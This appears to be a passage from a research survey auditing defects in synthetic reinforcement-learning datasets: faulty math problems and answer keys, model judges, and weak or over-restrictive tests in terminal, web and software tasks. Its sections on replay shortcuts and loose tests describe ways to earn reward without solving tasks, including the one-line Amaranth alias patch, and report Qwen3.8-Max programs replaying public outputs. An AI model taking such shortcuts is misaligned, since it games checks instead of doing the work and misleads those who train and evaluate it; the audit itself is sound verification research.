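| ScaleQuest | a model trained to write problems | 5.6% | 8.0% | 24.2% |
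| RV-Syn | a model given a working program | 0.9% | 1.4% | 44.4% |

Problems that models wrote directly are faulty more often than those in the two collections with human material. The difference is clear for ScaleQuest, whose 95% interval is 4.3–7.2%, but less clear for MathScale, whose interval of 1.0–2.6% overlaps Mammoth2's 0.5–1.7%. Mammoth2 has few faulty problems but the highest rate of faulty solutions.

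The solution rates need more caution. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on solutions to benchmark problems with known answers, and it rejected about 5.5% of the correct ones. A judge with that false-alarm rate would flag 5.5% of the solutions in a dataset with no faulty ones, which is the same rate reported for NuminaMath. Correcting for the judge's errors would lower Mammoth2's rate to about 6%, ScaleQuest's to about 3%, and NuminaMath's and MathScale's to almost zero. However, GPT-4o flagged only 1.4% of the solutions in RV-Syn, so its false-alarm rate must vary between datasets, and these corrections are rough at best. Wang and colleagues also read the flagged items from their own dataset and found that most had correct final answers, with small errors in the working. They don't describe doing this for the rival datasets, where it might also have cleared some items.

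The solution rates from GPT-4o's audit also probably describe new answers rather than the released keys. To compare problems fairly, Wang and colleagues replaced the answers in each rival dataset with new ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct before training on it, and they drew the audited items from each method's "training data".

If so, the last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. The small model missed the reference answer on 27% of the NuminaMath problems, but GPT-4o found fault with only 5.5% of the solutions. Either GPT-4o overlooked most of the wrong answers, or many of the reference answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues treat the misses as a measure of difficulty, which is reasonable for comparing training sets. An auditor who counted every miss as an error in the answer key would report a defect rate about five times as high as GPT-4o's verification found.

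NuminaMath's low rates in this table do not contradict the Heimdall audit, because the synthetic contest problems make up only about 7% of the collection, or about 72 items in a sample of 1,000. If half of them were defective, they would add only about 3.5 percentage points to the overall rate.

### Error types, and why their shares are not defect rates

Two labelled datasets break math errors down by type. Liang and colleagues built MathDebugger to test how well models find errors in synthetic questions and answers. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ValiMath, which covers only questions.

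| Set | Error type | What it covers | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDebugger, questions | Expression | grammar, ambiguity or clutter that obscures the question | 500 |
| | Lack of conditions | missing information that the solution needs | 500 |
| | Contradictions | conditions that conflict | 500 |
| | Unrealistic | impossible settings or results, such as half a person | 500 |
| MathDebugger, answers | Logic | a wrong method or a wrong equation | 317 |
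| | Computing | a slip in calculation after a correct setup | 232 |
| | Expression | sound mathematics, incomplete or unclear answer | 61 |
| ValiMath, questions | Instruction | leftover text such as "please rewrite", or a leaked answer | 143 |
| | Linguistic | spelling, grammar or broken formula code | 119 |
| | Domain | one condition that breaks a mathematical rule, such as a negative area | 171 |
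| | Contradiction | conditions that conflict | 300 |
| | Completeness | a goal that does not follow from the conditions | 115 |

Half of the questions in MathDebugger are faulty because Liang and colleagues wrote ten prompts that told models to produce particular errors, then balanced the set at 500 questions per type. That figure therefore does not estimate how often synthetic questions are faulty in general. The share of wrong answers, 610 of 2,000, depends on the models they chose to write the answers, one of which had only 1.5 billion parameters, and on the source problems. It was 20% for questions that started from grade-school problems and 37% for those that started from competition problems.

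ValiMath has a similar limitation. Shen and colleagues had five models write 10,000 new questions from NuminaMath seeds, and included small models because they make more mistakes. In early checks, fewer than 30% of the raw questions were faulty. To save the experts' time, Shen and colleagues used a model to select about 4,000 questions, aiming for three faulty questions to every sound one. In the released set, 848 of the 2,147 questions (39.5%) are faulty. That figure depends on the selection target and on the selecting model's mistakes, and none of the questions come from NuminaMath itself.

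The shares of the individual error types are no more reliable, because in both sets the annotators gave each faulty item only one label, for the first error they found. A ValiMath question with a spelling mistake and a contradiction therefore counts as linguistic, so the count of contradictions misses some. Some faults would also do little harm in reinforcement learning, since a misspelled question, or one whose answer is 3.5 people, can still have a correct answer key. Without the instruction and linguistic errors, ValiMath has 586 faulty questions, or 27% of the set.

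Labelled sets are more useful for testing the checkers. Liang and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores for GPT-4o (F1 combines precision and recall) imply that it flagged 56% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones in the easier part of MathDebugger, and 61% and 16% in the harder part. With false alarms at that rate, GPT-4o would have flagged more than 10% of the problems in every dataset that Wang and colleagues compared, but the highest rate was 5.6%. Wang and colleagues' prompt probably made GPT-4o more lenient. In that case it also missed more of the faulty problems, and the rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

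Models built for reasoning were not consistently better at judging whether a question was sound. DeepSeek-R1 correctly classified 71% of the easier questions and 75% of the harder ones, about the same as the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. In one failure, OpenAI's o1 accepted a geometry question that gives an angle as "30° or 45°", although the other conditions allow only one value. It checked that each step was possible but did not test all the conditions together. People also find these questions difficult. Annotators agreed on whether a question was sound with a kappa of 0.88 for the easier questions and 0.72 for the harder ones.

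Shen and colleagues also built a checker, MathQ-Verify, which splits a question into separate conditions and goals, tests for each of their error types in turn, and accepts the question only if it passes every test. Using DeepSeek-R1, it accepted 895 of the 1,299 sound questions and 137 of the 848 faulty ones. If it had the same error rates on a collection in which 5% of the questions were faulty, it would flag 34% of the collection, mostly sound questions, but only about 1.2% of the questions it accepted would be faulty. It would therefore be much better at cleaning the collection than at measuring its defect rate.

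Liang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to correct the questions flagged as faulty and had people judge the results. The corrections succeeded for 90–95% of the questions with expression or realism errors, but for only about half of those with contradictions or missing conditions.

### Human problems with copied or scanned answers

Many collections mix model-written and human-written problems, so a single error rate can cover both. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traced 1.45 million items from public reinforcement learning datasets and their source collections to where they first appeared. About 31% came from synthetic or partly synthetic sources. Most of the datasets were variants of a few shared sources, so one wrong answer key can appear in many of them.

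Reuse can also hide a defect. Huang and colleagues report that the Eurus-2-RL-Data dataset turned NuminaMath's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which many later datasets inherited. If the rabbit problem were converted this way with no other changes, its five wrong options would disappear, but its key would still be 17/24. The question would then be well posed, and only someone who solved it would notice the wrong key.

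Human-written problems have wrong keys for other reasons. Chen and colleagues found considerable noise in NuminaMath, a dataset drawn largely from online sources using text recognition and parsing software. A misread exponent can leave a sound problem with a key that no longer matches it. They had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each question up to eight times and kept the questions where the majority answer matched the key. The questions R1 consistently failed often had ambiguous wording or scanning errors, but they do not report a rate.

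Rastogi and colleagues checked the answer keys in a large human-written question bank, which the Indian education company PhysicsWallah uses internally. They started with 1.78 million questions in physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning, and removed those with images, broken formulas, missing information or unrelated subjects, leaving 1.36 million. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then solved each question, and a second model compared its answer with the key.

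The first attempt matched the key for about 80% of the questions. Four more attempts at the unmatched questions matched another 8% of the total, and sixteen more matched another 4%. About 8% never matched. Stopping after one attempt would have left 20% of the keys suspect, even though more than half of those matched later.

The unmatched 8% includes both wrong keys and sound questions that the model could not solve. Slight evidence suggests that difficulty is not the main cause. The unmatched share was almost the same in every subject, from 8.0% in chemistry to 8.7% in general reasoning, although the smaller model that Rastogi and colleagues later trained was much weaker in chemistry than in other subjects. The larger solver may not have shared that weakness. The 8% also leaves out wrong keys that the model matched in any of its 21 attempts.

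The number of wrong keys that survive depends heavily on the rule for accepting a match. The next table compares three rules, assuming the solver's attempts are independent. The rules correspond roughly to those used by He and colleagues (described below), Chen and colleagues, and Rastogi and colleagues.

| Rule for keeping an item | Sound and easy: 90% of attempts match | Sound and hard: 30% match | Wrong key: 10% match by mistake |
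|---|---|---|---|
| All of 3 attempts match | 73% kept | 3% kept | 0.1% kept |
| At least 5 of 8 match | 99% kept | 6% kept | under 0.1% kept |
| Any of 21 matches | 100% kept | over 99% kept | 89% kept |

The lenient rule keeps the hard problems, which are often the most useful for training, but also most wrong keys of this kind. The strict rules remove those keys, but also nearly all of the hard problems. Counting rejects as defects would therefore greatly overstate the defect rate under a strict rule and could understate it under the lenient one.

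He, Liang and colleagues (2025) kept a question in *DeepMath-103K* only if three DeepSeek-R1 solutions gave the same final answer, which also had to match the original source's answer when there was one. Most of their questions started as discussions on Math StackExchange, an online forum, and GPT-4o rewrote the conversational ones as questions with a single answer. Huang and colleagues classify this source as non-synthetic, but a rewrite can drop a condition or change what the question asks. The pipeline, which also filtered for difficulty and overlap with benchmarks, reduced 2.87 million raw questions to 95,000. He and colleagues then added 8,000 easier questions from another dataset.

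Agreement is weaker evidence when a question has few possible answers. He and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains true-or-false and multiple-choice questions whose answers a model could match by guessing. Three random guesses at a true-or-false question will all be wrong one time in eight. The paper reports no error rate for the keys that survived. Any wrong keys left among the 95,000 are answers that DeepSeek-R1 gave in all three attempts, so an audit that re-solved the questions with R1, or with a model trained on its solutions, would tend to confirm them.

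## Model judges and removed checks in terminal, web and software tasks

Terminal, web and software tasks are packages of files, and many defects are mismatches between two of them, such as a test for something that isn't in the instruction. Finding these mismatches requires reading all the files, and at the pace of QUEST's readers, one person would need over eight years to read 15,000 tasks. The makers of large collections therefore use model judges. Some judges receive the instruction, reference solution and verifier as text and score them against a written rubric. Others work as agents inside the task's container, opening files and running commands before they decide.

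### Hidden requirements in terminal tasks

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to choose 15,000 tasks for training a terminal agent with reinforcement learning. Models had generated the tasks in 15 rounds. In each round, they took accepted tasks from the previous round, added steps to the reference solutions, and then rewrote the environment, verifier and instruction to match. Before the judge read a task, its reference solution had to pass the verifier in a fresh container, which is the main condition of the admission check. The judge then scored each task on eight dimensions.

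| What the judge scored | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match between instruction and verifier | 20% |
| Fairness of the verifier | 15% |
| Coverage of the verifier | 10% |
| Correctness of the solution | 15% |
| Reasonableness of the solution | 10% |
| Quality of the instruction (two dimensions) | 20% together |
| Value for training | 10% |

The match between instruction and verifier had the largest weight because a hidden requirement penalizes the agent for missing a criterion it never saw. Every dimension except training value also had a minimum score. A task was rejected outright if it had hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution, or a verifier too weak to confirm that the agent had reached the goal.

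The judge read 15,000 tasks that had passed by execution. It accepted 5,902, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847, or 39%. This rate depends on where Yang and colleagues set the cut-offs, and would be 61% if the borderline tasks also counted as defective.

They then rewrote the instructions of 6,875 tasks, left everything else unchanged, and repeated the audit. A new instruction can state a requirement that was hidden, but it cannot fix a weak test or a wrong solution. More tasks went through this repair than the judge had rejected, which suggests that many of the problems were in the instructions. Even if every repaired task passed the second audit, the repaired tasks and those already accepted would total only 12,777, so at least 2,223 of the final 15,000 must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from borderline tasks that needed no repair.

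Weak tests matter more than usual in this collection because the agent's reward grows with the number of individual checks it passes. In a trial run on a sample of tasks, 93% had a record of these checks. For the other 7%, the verifier may not have produced the information the reward depends on.

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a much lower failure rate in *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, but they measured it after repair. They linked skills into a graph in which the result of one skill is the starting point of another, then sampled 3,721 paths and had models turn each one into a task. They checked each task by running its reference solution against the tests. A judge also looked for tests that demanded too much or too little and for instructions that gave away the solution. A task that failed either check went back to the model that built it, with an explanation,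 for up to three rounds of repair.

In the end, 3,560 tasks (95.7%) passed the execution check, and 3,423 (92.0%) passed both that check and the judge's review. An ordinary admission check, which only tests execution, would have let through the other 137 tasks, or 3.8% of those that passed execution. Tests that required more or less than the instruction caused 77% of the failed rubric checks. If that share holds for the 137 tasks, about 105 of them have this mismatch. Fan and colleagues keep the faulted tasks for imitation learning but drop them for reinforcement learning, where they could produce wrong rewards.

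Repair allowed 721 tasks to pass, so roughly a quarter of all the tasks failed at first. The repair loop makes the final figure harder to interpret. The builder revises a task until it passes, which can happen because the fault is gone or because the judge missed it. If a judge misses a certain fault 30% of the time, independently at each reading, a task that keeps the fault through its first version and three repairs has a 76% chance of passing at least one of the four readings.

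Attempts by strong models provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all three attempts on 121 tasks. If it attempted all 3,560 tasks, at most 3.4% are unsolvable. Hy3 Preview, a Tencent model, failed all three attempts on 1,352 tasks (38%), so failure on a task is weak evidence of a defect unless the model is very capable. Successful attempts also can't show that a test is too lenient, since a lenient test passes more attempts.

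### Three judges and four terminal datasets

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 5,723 terminal tasks from skills and compared them with three other datasets. Their collection is separate from the TerminalWorld benchmark. Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, explored each environment as agents and then scored it on four dimensions. The published scores range from 1.01 to 3.00, which suggests a scale of 1 to 3. The table gives the average of the three judges' scores, with the lowest and highest judges' scores in brackets.

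| Dataset | Real terminal work | Environment fits task | Environment quality | Verifier robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-World | 2.69 (2.64–2.72) | 2.97 (2.94–2.99) | 2.88 (2.77–3.00) | 2.89 (2.71–3.00) |
| Endless Terminals | 2.32 (2.10–2.54) | 2.91 (2.89–2.94) | 2.88 (2.74–2.96) | 2.92 (2.81–2.98) |
| TermiGen | 2.00 (1.93–2.07) | 2.59 (2.45–2.73) | 2.54 (2.44–2.75) | 2.33 (2.24–2.42) |
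| TerminalTraj | 2.08 (1.91–2.22) | 1.09 (1.06–1.12) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) | 1.93 (1.80–2.15) |

All three judges scored TerminalTraj far below the other datasets on the fit between environment and task and on environment quality, but they disagreed about smaller differences. Claude and Kimi both gave Endless Terminals a higher score for environment quality than Terminal-World, the dataset by Cheng and colleagues, and Kimi also scored its verifiers higher. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless write that their dataset comes first on every dimension with every judge. The published average for Terminal-World's verifiers is 2.92, but the three judges' scores average 2.89, slightly below the average for Endless Terminals.

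TerminalTraj's scores may depend on whether the judges could open its environments. Cheng and colleagues left this dataset out of another experiment because its container images are not publicly available. A judge that cannot start an environment would probably give it the lowest score, however good its tasks are. Missing images are a serious defect for someone who wants to train on the release, but they are not evidence about the quality of the instructions or tests.

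Cheng and colleagues give each judge's scores for this comparison but no agreement statistic. They did measure agreement in a separate exercise, where four judges scored 500 written task specifications before anyone had built the environments. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges give identical scores and near 0 when they agree no better than chance, was 0.77. It ranged from 0.71 for the quality of the solving guidelines to 0.81 for the quality of the instructions. Three people scored 200 of the specifications and averaged 4.14 out of 5, close to the judges' 4.18, though the people and the models could have marked down different ones.

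A separate experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the high scores for Terminal-World's verifiers. Cheng and colleagues drew 300 attempts that the verifiers had failed and showed four judges the instruction and full record of each. By majority vote, the judges rated 67.7% of the attempts complete (95% interval 62–73%, kappa 0.74). One of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash, had built the environments and their tests, and it rated 70.3% of the attempts complete.

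If the judges are right, the verifiers reject about half of all correct attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 passes 39.8% of the tasks, so out of 100 attempts the verifiers accept about 40 and reject 60, and 41 of the rejected attempts would be correct. The model's true success rate would then be about 80%. Cheng and colleagues take the low pass rate as a sign that their tasks are harder than those in three other datasets, where the same model passes 58–80%, but false negatives could explain much of that gap.

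The judges probably overcount wrongly rejected attempts, though, because they read the record of each attempt but did not inspect the finished files. An agent that skips one requirement can still leave a convincing record. Cheng and colleagues think that most steps in these attempts are right and that a few critical steps cause the failures. If so, many of the rejections would be fair. Their checks on the tests could still have missed some that reject correct attempts. They required every test to run and to fail on the starting state, but did not run a reference solution to show that a correct attempt would pass.

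### Clarity and alignment in software tasks

For software tasks, human labels make it possible to measure how often a judge is wrong. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) built a judge for tasks that were mined from pull requests and had all passed an admission check. The judge works as an agent in the task's container, reads the code and tests, and answers two questions: whether the instruction is clear enough to act on, and whether the tests match it. The version that was most accurate on the second question took 27 turns per task on average and decided by a vote of three runs. The faults in the tasks included instructions only a few words long, references to private Slack discussions, and tests that expected a spelling mistake in the output.

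That version was given a few worked examples and the reference patch. Its precision was 100% and its recall 83.1% on clarity, compared with 75.9% and 87.2% on the match between tests and instruction. Both measures are named for a desirable property, which suggests that sound tasks are the positive class, and the match percentages fit a set with 47 well-matched tasks. If so, the judge approved 41 of those 47 tasks and another 13 whose tests did not match the instruction, so 24% of the approved tasks (with an interval of 15–37%) would still be defective.

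Without the reference patch, the judge approved 37 of the 47 sound tasks and 10 mismatched ones. Including the patch therefore increased approvals of both kinds of task. A judge given the solution may fail to detect that the instruction omits a requirement, because the solution already supplies it. Human readers who have the reference solution could easily make the same mistake.

The Qwen Team also compared task quality with how often one of its own models solved each SWE-rebench task over repeated attempts. Low-quality tasks made up a much larger share of the tasks the model never solved, while high-quality tasks dominated the groups it solved often. Selecting tasks because a model fails them therefore concentrates defects. The 864 unsolved tasks that supply QUEST's rewards raise this concern.

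Each task in SWE-rebench V2 has one of eight diagnostic labels. Badertdinov and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b choose the label after reading the issue, the tests and the reference patch.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Clear problem, and tests that match it |
| B1 | A correct fix may fail because of unrelated tests |
| B2 | Tests expect names or signatures that the issue does not give |
| B3 | Essential information sits behind a link |
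| B4 | The issue lacks expected behaviour, steps to reproduce or acceptance criteria |
| B5 | The reference patch contains unrelated changes that the tests may require |
| B6 | The task needs domain knowledge found in neither the issue nor the code |
| B7 | Some tests sit inside the part of the patch that should hold only the fix |

Codes B2 to B6 mostly describe kinds of underspecification. B1 is less clear-cut, because a failing test elsewhere in the project can mean that the fix really broke something. To counter B2, Badertdinov and colleagues give the agent a list of the functions and classes that the tests call, with their signatures, so it can learn the expected names without seeing the tests.

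A test of the labels had five models attempt A tasks and B tasks with similar languages and patch sizes. With three attempts per task, the models solved 26–34% of the A tasks and 4–8% of the B tasks. The labels clearly identify something that makes models less likely to succeed. Part of it may be ordinary difficulty, because an issue that leaves out details is harder to resolve even when a careful engineer could infer them. The models did solve a few B tasks, so some are solvable as they stand.

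All of these tasks had already passed a filter that required three judges to each find the issue text adequate. Badertdinov and colleagues compared candidate judges and prompts on 1,699 issues that three people had each rated, taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. With the prompt they chose, 83% of the issues that gpt-oss-120b flagged were underspecified according to the human ratings, but the model flagged only 10% of all the underspecified issues. They chose this prompt because they cared more about avoiding false alarms. Requiring approval from all three judges should catch more underspecified issues. The filter removed 8,300 of 41,349 tasks (20%).

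The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that human raters judged about 38% of the 1,699 issues underspecified. The standard was strict because the harshest of three ratings decided each case. If the same share applied to the 41,349 candidates and the filter removed only underspecified tasks, 22% of the remaining tasks would still fail that standard. The diagnostic labels may also miss some of these tasks, because gpt-oss-120b assigns the labels and is also one of the filter's judges. Audits that run alternative patches against the same tasks do not depend on that model's judgment.

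Problem statements written by models can also reveal too much. Badertdinov and colleagues generated statements for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with detailed requirements, and had a judge compare each one with the benchmark's own text. The judge found extra implementation details in 117 of them (23.0%) and an explicit solution in 12 (2.4%). These tasks remain solvable, but the agent is rewarded for a solution partly given in the statement. The pull-request part of SWE-rebench V2 uses model-written statements like these.

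### Repaired websites

Comparing a collection before and after repair, or with and without a particular check, is a more direct way to measure how many bad tasks the check keeps out, since a judge's scores do not show this.

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took the first approach with 500 generated websites and their 6,842 tasks. Each website has linked pages and a database, and each task has a program that checks the stored data to determine whether the agent has completed it. The raw websites averaged 12.4 defects each. The most common were invalid or placeholder content and structural faults such as broken links. Missing buttons and steps were rarer but the most likely to make a task impossible. Some pages also contradicted one another, such as by giving the same item different attributes.

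Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible before repair. This share could not have been inferred from the number of defects per website, because one broken link can block several tasks while placeholder text may block none. Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to check links, database fields and page elements, and models to check meaning, consistency and feasibility. They first repaired severe defects and those that had caused others. They considered repair complete when no critical defect remained and every task had at least one sequence of actions that satisfied its completion program.

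Zhang and colleagues found that 5.2% of the tasks were still infeasible after repair. The stopping rule should have left none, so the repair probably ended on some websites before it had fixed every task.

Feasibility is a limited standard because it requires only that some sequence of actions satisfy the completion program, which may check the wrong thing. Suppose a task asks the agent to cancel an order, but the program checks for a new delivery address. The task is feasible as long as the address form works, yet an agent that cancels the order as asked receives no reward.

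### Removing checks from scientific tasks

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, removed checks and counted what passed without them. In their tasks, an agent must reproduce the behaviour of existing software. In one, a design program generates a box with a snap-on lid. The agent sees the shape for a height of 16 mm and must write a program that also produces the right shape for a hidden height of 21 mm. The collection has 3,000 tasks from 500 workflows. Two people spent about 336 hours building the workflows, or about 40 minutes for each one that passed validation.

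The reference outputs come from running the real software, so no model has to write an answer key. A task T enters the collection only if V(T) equals 1:

V(T) = D(T) × C(T) × I(T) × Pass(T, g*) × (1 − Pass(T, b₁)) × (1 − Pass(T, b₂)) × (1 − Pass(T, b₃))

Every term is 0 or 1. D requires the workflow to give the same output when it runs again, C requires outputs in a consistent format, and I requires the output to change when the input changes. Pass(T, g*) is 1 if the reference program passes, as in an ordinary admission check. The last three terms require the failure of three wrong programs that only replay the public examples. One returns the most common public output, another returns the output for the most similar public input, and the third returns the public output closest to the hidden answer, which a real agent could not know.

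Li and colleagues removed the replay checks and the output comparison in turn, rebuilding the collection each time. They counted a task as invalid if its reference outputs were incorrect or if a shortcut could solve it.

| Checks used | Tasks | Invalid | Solvable by replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without output comparison | 3,348 | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Without replay checks | 3,252 | 9.9% | 6.8% |

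Without the replay checks, a program that ignores its input and repeats a public example would have earned full reward on about 220 tasks. The ordinary admission check cannot find these tasks because their reference programs work correctly. Models do use this shortcut. In 2,781 workspaces left by Qwen3.8-Max, 75 programs replayed public outputs directly, and 1,591 returned the same output for different hidden inputs.

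The 9.9% rate is harder to explain. Removing the replay checks added 252 tasks, or 7.7% of the enlarged collection, but a 9.9% rate means about 322 invalid tasks. If the original 3,000 tasks had no defects, the rate could not exceed 7.7% even if every added task was invalid. Li and colleagues may have drawn new inputs when they rebuilt the collection, or estimated the rate from a sample. The other figures are consistent with the task counts. Removing the output comparison added 348 tasks, and 8.0% of the enlarged collection is about 268, so roughly three-quarters of the tasks this check had excluded were invalid.

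The three replay programs are crude, and a task on which they fail might still accept a subtler mistake, so Li and colleagues also tested the verifiers on altered outputs. They set the comparison rules first, then made 400 harmless changes and 800 harmful ones to outputs from 100 tasks. The harmful changes included wrong units, values just beyond a limit, and mixtures of results from different inputs. The verifiers accepted three of the 800 harmful changes (0.4%) and rejected six of the 400 harmless ones (1.5%).

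Two people judged a balanced set of 200 of these outputs for equivalence to the reference, without knowing the verifier's decisions. Once they had settled their disagreements, their judgments showed that the verifiers had wrongly accepted 2 of 100 bad outputs and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 good ones. All six false rejections in the larger test were three-dimensional shapes with the right surface but a different arrangement of facets, and that test included only 24 valid shapes.

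## Running alternative patches against released software tasks

Li and colleagues altered outputs; the equivalent for a software task is to write a new patch, apply it to the old code and run the task's tests. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of released tasks. They were building a system for training software agents and wanted to know which public tasks give trustworthy rewards.

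The audit started with 21,099 tasks: 3,606 from R2E-Gym, 6,584 from SWE-rebench V2 and 10,909 from Scale-SWE. All are in Python, which accounts for only about a fifth of the issue-based tasks in SWE-rebench V2. Scale-SWE's makers had released only 20,000 of their 100,000 tasks by February 2026, according to their model's release page, *Scale-SWE-Agent* (2026). The audit's rates may not carry over to other languages or to the unreleased tasks.

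### Re-running the admission check

All three collections had already applied an admission check, which Liu and colleagues repeated without a model. They also recorded every assertion (a single comparison inside a test) to find which ones fail on the old code and pass on the patched code.

| | R2E-Gym | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the start | 3,606 | 6,584 | 10,909 | 21,099 |
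| No container image | 0 | 0 | 310 | 310 |
| No reliable measurement | 69 | 317 | 197 | 583 |
| Failed validation | 22 (0.6%) | 959 (14.6%) | 1,364 (12.5%) | 2,345 (11.1%) |
| Passed | 3,515 | 5,308 | 9,038 | 17,861 |

Of the tasks, 3,238 (15.3%) dropped out, but not all of them are defective. The 310 tasks with no container image cannot run at all, which is a fault in the release. Liu and colleagues could not get a reliable measurement for another 583. In 193 of these the sandbox or a command failed, and in 321 the test suite did not run or the test program could not load it. In the other 69, the patched code failed its own suite. They do not count these 69 as defects, because when a collection's reference patches are sound, such a failure more often means that the auditor has misread the suite.

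The remaining 2,345 tasks failed validation. In 1,652, the reference patch does not make the task's own fail-to-pass tests pass. Another 391 have no usable fail-to-pass test, for example because the listed tests already pass on the old code. In 126, the reference patch does not fit the code it is supposed to change. The last 176 use a test framework that the assertion recorder could not read, which looks more like a limit of the audit than a fault in the tasks. Without them, the failure rate is 10.3%.

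The 14.6% failure rate for SWE-rebench V2 tasks is surprising, because Badertdinov and colleagues had kept only tasks that gave the same results in three runs. They warn, however, that outside packages and network resources can change or disappear even when the container stays the same. Machine load also affects the results. When Liu and colleagues repeated the check on 5,351 tasks that had passed it, 136 (2.5%) failed. They retried a sample of these failures with fewer containers running at once, and about one in five passed. Some of the failures in the table are therefore probably noise.

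### Writing wrong patches and different correct ones

Liu and colleagues then applied the verifier V to more than the admission check's two states. For each of the 17,861 tasks that passed, they gave a model judge, Qwen3.8-27B, the issue text, the tests, the reference patch, the assertion records and a shell. The judge answered three questions in order, and a task's verdict came from the first one it failed:

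1. Does the reference patch fix the issue?
2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests demand?

To answer the second question, the judge wrote patches of its own and scored them with the same program that computes rewards during training. Some were plausible but wrong, such as a patch that fixes the reported example but not the general problem. Others were correct but worked differently from the reference patch. If e_w is the state after a wrong patch and e_c the state after a correct one, the two main verdicts are:

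too loose: V(e_w) is true for some wrong patch w

over-restrictive: V(e_c) is false for some correct patch c

A loose suite gives false positives and an over-restrictive one gives false negatives.

A SWE-rebench V2 task from WALinuxAgent, a Microsoft tool for Linux machines in its cloud, has an over-restrictive test. The issue is that the help text leaves out an option. The existing function prints the help text, but the task's only fail-to-pass test requires the function to return it. The judge's patch added the option to the printed text, and the judge confirmed that it appeared in the program's help output. The patch scored 0 even though it fully resolved the issue.

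When a task failed only the third question, the judge could rewrite its issue but change nothing else. One such task comes from Cookiecutter, a tool that creates project folders from templates. The issue asks that existing files be kept when a hook (a script that runs during generation) fails. Two of the three fail-to-pass tests also require the files to be kept when a template contains an undefined variable. A patch that does only what the issue asks passes one of the three tests and earns no reward. The judge added the wider requirement to the issue and kept the task.

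The order of the questions prevents the judge from "repairing" the WALinuxAgent task in the same way. Adding an instruction to return the help text would make the issue match the test, but it would turn a bug report into a request to copy the reference patch's design.

### The Amaranth rename

One SWE-rebench V2 task is based on an issue in Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital hardware. Python 3.11 renamed its class EnumMeta to EnumType, and the issue is a request for Amaranth to do the same. The task has 20 fail-to-pass tests, so the check looks thorough.

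The test file begins by importing EnumType, which doesn't exist in the old code, so the import fails and none of the tests pass. Once the reference patch adds the name, all 20 tests pass, and so does the admission check. Only one other line in the tests involves the rename, an assertion that a particular enumeration is not an instance of EnumType.

The judge's wrong patch was a single line:

EnumType = EnumMeta

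The patch gives the class a second name and leaves the original in place. The import works, all 20 tests pass, and the patch earns full reward. The judge concluded that the tests are too loose. They are not over-restrictive, because a genuine rename that the judge wrote also passed.

The tests are weak, but it is debatable whether the patch is wrong. Python 3.11 keeps EnumMeta as a second name for EnumType so that older programs keep working. The judge's line would also let Amaranth's users use either name, and the main visible difference would be the class's reported name. The two-sentence issue does not make clear whether that is enough.

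Liu and colleagues give two clearer examples. In an R2E-Gym task from the image library Pillow, a function that should invert black-and-white images crashes instead. The only test that determines the reward calls the function but ignores the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. In a Scale-SWE task, a property should be true only for Python imports that start with a dot, such as "from .utils import x". The judge's patch looked for a dot anywhere in the module name, which made the property true for "import foo.bar" as well, a case the issue explicitly rules out. The patch passed all three fail-to-pass tests and 57 others because none used a name like foo.bar.

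### Verdicts by collection

| Verdict | R2E-Gym (3,515) | SWE-rebench V2 (5,308) | Scale-SWE (9,038) | All (17,861) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, issue unchanged | 50.0% | 24.5% | 35.5% | 35.1% |
| Kept after rewriting the issue | 9.4% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 6.9% |
| Tests too loose | 28.1% | 21.8% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Tests over-restrictive | 8.0% | 23.1% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Tests check something else | 0.8% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
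| Reference patch inadequate | 2.7% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| Judge error or failed rewrite | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The judge found at least one fault in about 65% of tasks that had passed the admission check twice, once when the makers ran it and once when Liu and colleagues did. The SWE-rebench V2 tasks had also passed the three-judge filter on issue clarity.

Each task has only one verdict, so the individual rates somewhat understate how common each defect is. Another 307 tasks had loose tests but were counted as having an inadequate reference patch, and including them raises the share with loose tests to 31.7%. The judge also flagged the issue as underspecified in 2,027 tasks (11.3%) but rewrote only 1,233 of them, mostly because the others had already failed an earlier question. The flag was about four times as common among over-restrictive tasks (14.9%) as among loose ones (3.8%),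 as one would expect when tests require a design that the issue never mentions.

SWE-rebench V2 differs most from the other two collections in how well the parts of a task match. In 21.5% of its tasks, the tests check something other than what the problem statement describes, or the reference patch is inadequate, compared with 3.5% for R2E-Gym and 6.0% for Scale-SWE. The difference is probably due to who wrote the problem statements and when. In these SWE-rebench V2 tasks, a user or developer described a problem before anyone had fixed it. The pull request that closed the issue may have solved only part of the problem, or made other changes and added tests for those as well. In the other two collections, a model wrote the statement after seeing the patch, so the statement tends to describe what the patch does.

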